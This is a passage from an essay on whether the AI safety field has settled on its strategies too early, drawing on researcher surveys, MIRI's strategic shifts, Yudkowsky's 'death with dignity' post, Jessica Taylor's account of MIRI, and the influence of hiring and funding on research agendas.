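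A colleague could also ask what the researcher would do with five more years. If she immediately describes a different project, the shortage of time explains her choice, and she should reconsider it if her timeline lengthens. If she would do exactly the same thing, she either thinks the plan is best however much time she has or has stopped looking for alternatives. Offering her a week to talk to critics of the plan may help show which is true. A week is such a small part of three years that, if she has that long left, lack of time is a poor reason to refuse.

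None of these signs is conclusive, because people can invent odds and later explain away the conditions they wrote down. Ben, who sees no hope of improving on his director's plan, could still produce a careful document with a 70 per cent estimate, two rejected alternatives and a promise to stop if the method fails on larger models. If the method did fail on one and he decided that the model was an unusual case, his colleagues would learn more about his commitment from that decision than from the document.

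## Whether AI safety has settled on a strategy too early

The argument from stress would hold across AI safety only if the field resembled Ben's team, which has one director and one plan. Researchers would have to see little hope of improving on the strategy their leading figures favour (step 3), and they would need to have agreed on it before examining the alternatives (step 5). They disagree too much about priorities for this to describe the whole field, though some groups come closer.

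### Disagreement about priorities

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean found them more divided than an outsider might expect. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. They also disagreed about what mistakes the field had made. Some said it had ignored policy for too long, some that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause, and others that it had encouraged a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them.

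McLean chose his interviewees partly for their range of opinion, so they probably disagreed more than a random sample would have. But he could not get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which many interviewees criticised and whose staff would have widened the range further. One of the interviewees' more common complaints was that people in the field did not think independently enough.

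The 2026 summit survey asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into addressing various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents agreed most strongly about the danger that a group of people would use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on this, and the average answer was +0.78. The average was −0.14 for takeover by a misaligned AI, the field's original concern. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

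One commenter suspected that respondents had read the question differently. Some may have wanted the whole field to grow and asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to rate something lower. The commenter also noted that widely read memos at the summit had promoted work on human takeovers. Even so, a group stuck on its first strategy would be unlikely to lower its rating of the problem it was founded to solve.

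The split by timeline is harder to interpret. Frightened people might fall back on the danger they know best, as threat-rigidity theory predicts. But someone who expects AGI in 2029 also has an ordinary reason to want more work on controlling it, since there is less time left to do that work.

Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked near the top. Only 15 per cent, or about nine people, chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. The others may still value it highly but think it already has enough resources. Either way, the field's leaders see room to improve on technical research as a plan.

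### Popular research and neglected research

The evidence that AI safety has settled on particular approaches is better for technical research. Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers how promising they found existing lines of work. Respondents favoured evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, and interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. They were less keen on getting AI to solve alignment, and least keen on theoretical work. Yet they doubted that existing research covered the range of plausible approaches.

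These answers do not fit groupthink well. Janis's groups overrated their plan, whereas these researchers thought the field was missing something even though they had favourite approaches. Most of them may have left the search for what was missing to others, which can happen if each researcher sensibly picks work where she expects to make progress and nobody is responsible for the gaps.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they give quick, measurable and prestigious results. Their employer, AE Studio, has an interest in this conclusion because it specialises in neglected approaches. Two of McLean's interviewees gave a better reason to favour such work. They argued for concentrating on AI systems like today's, whether or not those are the likeliest route to human-level AI, because researchers can already study them, unlike designs that nobody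 has invented yet. Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, cautioned that not long before, many people had expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about.

Short timelines may also lead researchers to skip writing up their work for publication, which would expose their mistakes. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research similarly complained about how slow academic conferences are; the fastest take about three months to publish a paper.

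Hobbhahn's point is a good reason not to wait for a conference but a weak reason not to write the paper, since a team can post its results online at once and keep working while critics read them. Writing takes time but can also save some. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and then reinvent existing methods. Spending six months rediscovering a known technique would be most harmful for a team that expects AGI in two years.

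Hilton was describing how such a person might reason, and did not say how many do. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. Of these reasons, only being busy has much to do with time. Believing that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague would cut a group off from criticism even if AGI were a century away.

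### The same alarm for two decades

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer called Valentine, argues more broadly that the forum's community has kept basically the same approach to AI risk for about two decades. Valentine joined that community in 2011. In this account, the community frightens people into giving money, frightening others, or finding and becoming alignment researchers. Valentine compared the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever while repeating itself, because AGI is always just around the corner and the situation always seems worse than before.

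Valentine thought fear was a reasonable way to rouse people in a burning house but a poor one in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, because people cannot stay alarmed for decades without wearing themselves out. Valentine also suggested that some of the fear comes from early childhood pain that people project onto the world, but admitted that this would be hard to disprove and that the danger could be real either way. Valentine proposed that the community pause in January 2028 and seriously reconsider its approach if the situation felt much the same as in 2025.

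The first reply objected that most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would give them little reason to change their minds. The summit's median of 2033 supports this objection. The charge that nothing really changes also looks weaker after METR assessed in autumn 2026 that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up, since growing alarm is appropriate if the danger is growing too.

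Whether the strategy has stayed the same depends on how broadly one describes it. "Frighten people into action" covers both a mathematician recruiting students in 2008 and a campaigner briefing members of parliament in 2026, although their plans differ. Valentine did say that the tactics had changed. But setting a date to reconsider the whole approach is a good idea even if the approach is right, and anyone who thinks 2028 is too early could choose a later date.

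### Agreement within camps

AI safety researchers could be divided as a field and still agree too readily within their own groups. In an online discussion around 2020, one researcher recalled that a few years earlier, people in effective altruism who worried about the far future had felt strongly that AI was by far the most urgent problem. The researcher said that people had considered all the existing criticisms weak, and that some had wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful. The mood was calmer by 2020, but many of the arguments that had changed people's minds could have been published ten years earlier, and some had been. The researcher concluded that something had gone wrong with how the community formed its beliefs, and that people had deferred to each other too much.

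A second participant remembered the same period differently, saying that researchers had disagreed about the basic questions all along, few had changed their minds, and some who disagreed had largely stopped talking to each other. The participant had shared an office for months with people whose views seemed badly wrong to them, and had never raised the subject. They thought this separation might be healthy, since groups that can't settle a dispute may do best to try different approaches.

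The two memories are compatible if each person mostly noticed the people around them. In a field divided into camps, a survey could find a wide range of opinion even though most researchers rarely heard a good argument against their own view. Groupthink could occur within the camps, as Janis's theory allows, but it would not explain why the camps chose different strategies.

MIRI has the best public record of any camp, but even its researchers disagreed about the size of the danger. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed them around 2021, and the five who replied put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. So the most hopeful thought success 17 times as likely as the least hopeful did (34 per cent against 2). All five were more pessimistic than the median respondent at the 2026 summit, though the questions differed.

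### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, announced on LessWrong that the institute's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, but according to Bensinger the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky thought that humanity would almost certainly fail to align AI in time and that nobody had a workable plan. He urged people to keep improving the chance of survival even if they did not believe they would succeed.

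He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent adds about one bit, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent adds about 0.06. On this scale, someone who expects to fail can still count a tiny improvement in the chance of survival as an achievement.

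Yudkowsky had little hope in Janis's literal sense, but he had no favoured plan to protect. When asked in late 2021 how he would redirect the field's researchers, he first said he didn't know. He was therefore more like Ada, who thinks every plan will fail, than like Ben. According to the conflict model, such a person will avoid the problem. He did write that he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard, but he attributed this to burnout and the poor odds, and he was still writing at length about the danger.

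Yudkowsky spent much of the post warning against the kind of thinking that Janis feared. He described people who adopt a comforting assumption because "we're all dead anyways" if it is false, and who then do the same with the next unpleasant fact. Someone who relies on three independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has only a 0.8 per cent chance of being real. He thought people who faced the facts would be better able to use any unexpected good news.

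Another part of the post could end the search for options. Yudkowsky wrote that if an idea in a field like this one seems at first to have a 40 per cent chance of working, its real chance is zero. He had reasons for pessimism, since untested technology usually fails in ways its designers did not foresee. But a reader who applied the rule strictly could reject almost any proposal without studying it. In the earlier model, the rule sets the chance of finding a better plan close to zero before the search begins.

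One of the most prominent replies to Yudkowsky's post rejected the whole attitude as giving up, and its author expected to fight less hard if dignity were the goal. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* did not dispute Yudkowsky's view of the odds but objected that the mindset was depressing. It proposed playing to one's outs, a card-game term for the cards that could still save a losing player. Another reader put the chance of success at about 30 per cent but welcomed the post because they thought people should share their beliefs. One said the post had persuaded them to work on alignment, since the experts evidently had no solution.

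At least one reader did defer, writing that if Yudkowsky and MIRI considered doom the most likely outcome, they did too, because of their high regard for MIRI's reasoning. That fits Kruglanski's point about fear of error. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky seemed to dismiss most other approaches to alignment without telling people what to do instead. Bensinger answered with a list that included finding ways to understand AI models, recruiting physicists for their different perspective, and building teams that could act quickly on a breakthrough. He added that MIRI's researchers did not need Yudkowsky's approval for what they worked on.

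MIRI then changed its strategy. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, had already written that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, his successor wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough, but that the release of ChatGPT had made governments more willing to discuss extinction. From 2023 MIRI therefore sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and tried to explain the danger to a wide audience. It continued some research but expected to give it a lower priority.

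MIRI's leaders admitted that their research had failed and moved into work in which they had little experience. If low hope had made them cling to their plan, they would likely have defended the research and explained away its failure. They changed course when a better option seemed to appear, which suggests that pessimism had not stopped them looking for one. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a representative said that MIRI meant to try things unlike anything it had tried before, and admitted that its past was therefore a poor guide for donors.

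The new strategy could still be premature. One reader noted that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted humans to enhance their own intelligence before attempting alignment, and asked why pursuing a halt was a better use of effort than working on enhancement. Another replied that enhancement was decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away. A critic predicted that MIRI would achieve little politically and would discourage people from technical research. Most of the other replies welcomed the change. The disagreement over enhancement, like the earlier calculation about searching, depends on how much time is left, since a plan that needs thirty years is of little use to someone who expects to have five.

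### Short timelines and secrecy

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published an account of her time there in 2021. It describes something closer to Janis's condition than the events of 2022. She recalled that in early 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. MIRI's leaders came to share this belief, she wrote, and the organisation became much more secretive. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, but to describe their projects to an executive, who could put them in touch with people doing similar work.

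Taylor thought AGI was further off. She wrote that people tried hard to change her mind and discouraged her from publishing her estimate because open discussion might bring AGI sooner. Someone told her that disagreeing meant she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would reject this argument.

According to Taylor, people around MIRI believed they could solve the problem before anyone built AGI largely because they were "actually trying" and others were not. She reports that several said there would have been no real chance of saving the world without Yudkowsky. If her account is right, hope was low in Janis's sense, because these people, like Ben, were optimistic about their own group's plan and expected little from anyone else's. They also faced a grave danger that seemed to be approaching.

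Others disputed parts of Taylor's account or what it showed. A reply from MIRI's leadership accepted that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Several commenters objected that she had treated MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that ran workshops, as having one culture. Taylor had written that she would probably not have been hired if she had trusted her own judgement over the organisation's. A commenter who knew MIRI's hiring well replied that it chose people mainly for their ability in philosophy and was unusually willing to take on eccentrics.

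The disagreement about secrecy was more substantial. One commenter thought that talk of short timelines had helped encourage OpenAI to build larger models, which sped up progress. If so, MIRI had reason to be cautious, though this commenter still considered public discussion worth the risk. Another could see why MIRI would keep ideas from the public but thought it "nuts" to keep them from its own researchers, who already understood the danger.

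Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in October 2017, and much of the argument was about its cause. The blogger Scott Alexander attributed it largely to a critic of MIRI with whom she had spent time. In *Occupational Infohazards*, her reply, she noted that her post's score had fallen from above 200 to 61 after his comment, which had itself reached 382. Readers may have been punishing a dissenter or may have decided that she had left out something important. Yudkowsky and others thought the omission made her post misleading. The scores are at most weak evidence about what happened at MIRI four years earlier, since most of those readers had not been there.

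The secrecy matters more for step 5, because researchers who don't know what their colleagues are doing can't tell them that it won't work. MIRI's leaders took about three years to announce that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed, and open criticism might have shown this sooner. But Taylor does not identify a better line of research that MIRI refused to consider. She thinks too little attention went to the view that AGI was further away. On that point MIRI may have been closer to the truth than she was, since 15 years from 2017 is 2032, a year before the summit's median date.

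Her account does not require Janis's mechanism either. Someone who calmly believes that a careless remark could speed up a dangerous technology has a reason to keep secrets. The security officers at Los Alamos were also following a policy when they kept scientists from hearing each other's doubts. If short timelines harmed MIRI's thinking, it may have been by cutting its researchers off from criticism, whether or not anyone found agreement comforting. That would fit McCauley's finding that isolation predicted groupthink and stress did not.

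### Other sources of agreement

People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field, and organisations tend to hire people they agree with. The commenter who defended MIRI's hiring admitted that MIRI used agreement as a rough test of competence. The commenter thought academic philosophy does the same, because interviewers have little else to go on when nobody can check the answers. MIRI staff had also tried to learn from people with very different views, but the two sides found it hard to understand each other, and the staff partly gave up. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that vetting a stranger took far more effort than hiring someone he knew.

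If selection is the main cause, newcomers should already agree with their camp when they arrive, and people who change their minds should leave. Stress should instead make the same people agree more as the danger grows. Some cases fit selection. One researcher who came to AI safety from another branch of computer science says that he and several others chose to work with machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he had decided existing methods would be enough. His departure made those who stayed slightly more uniform in their worry, though nobody had pressured them. He was also an optimist with low hope in Janis's sense, since he saw no point in looking for anything better.

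Researchers may also agree because they have looked at the same evidence. If so, their views should move in both directions as the news changes, and some of the people who change their minds should have no group to please. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from between 40 and 50 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent. His new figure assumed no further progress on alignment. Paul Christiano's warning in November went in the opposite direction. A group protecting its shared view would probably explain away news like Dalrymple's. But shared evidence can't fully explain the agreement, because the wider AI profession could read most of the same papers and worried much less.

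Employers and funders influence what researchers work on, whatever they believe. If this is the explanation, research should follow funding, differ between employers, and sometimes conflict with what researchers say anonymously, whereas Janis's theory predicts that people will sincerely believe in the work they do. About two-thirds of Berg and colleagues' respondents supported pausing or slowing the development of AI, although they worked in technical research. The two are compatible, but nothing in the survey suggests that respondents had persuaded themselves that technical work was enough. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's lengthy review of papers discouraged people from starting projects that it might not let them publish.

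Interpretability is the clearest example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers connected with them. In 2024, two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave more mundane reasons for the interest: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. Google DeepMind's later decision to cut back some of its interpretability work showed how much one company can change what researchers do without any change in how frightened they are.

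Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. If its staff share a blind spot, hundreds of researchers could neglect the same option, even if only the few people who approve the grants are under any pressure to agree. But this funding does not prevent all criticism, since Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which published most of these complaints.
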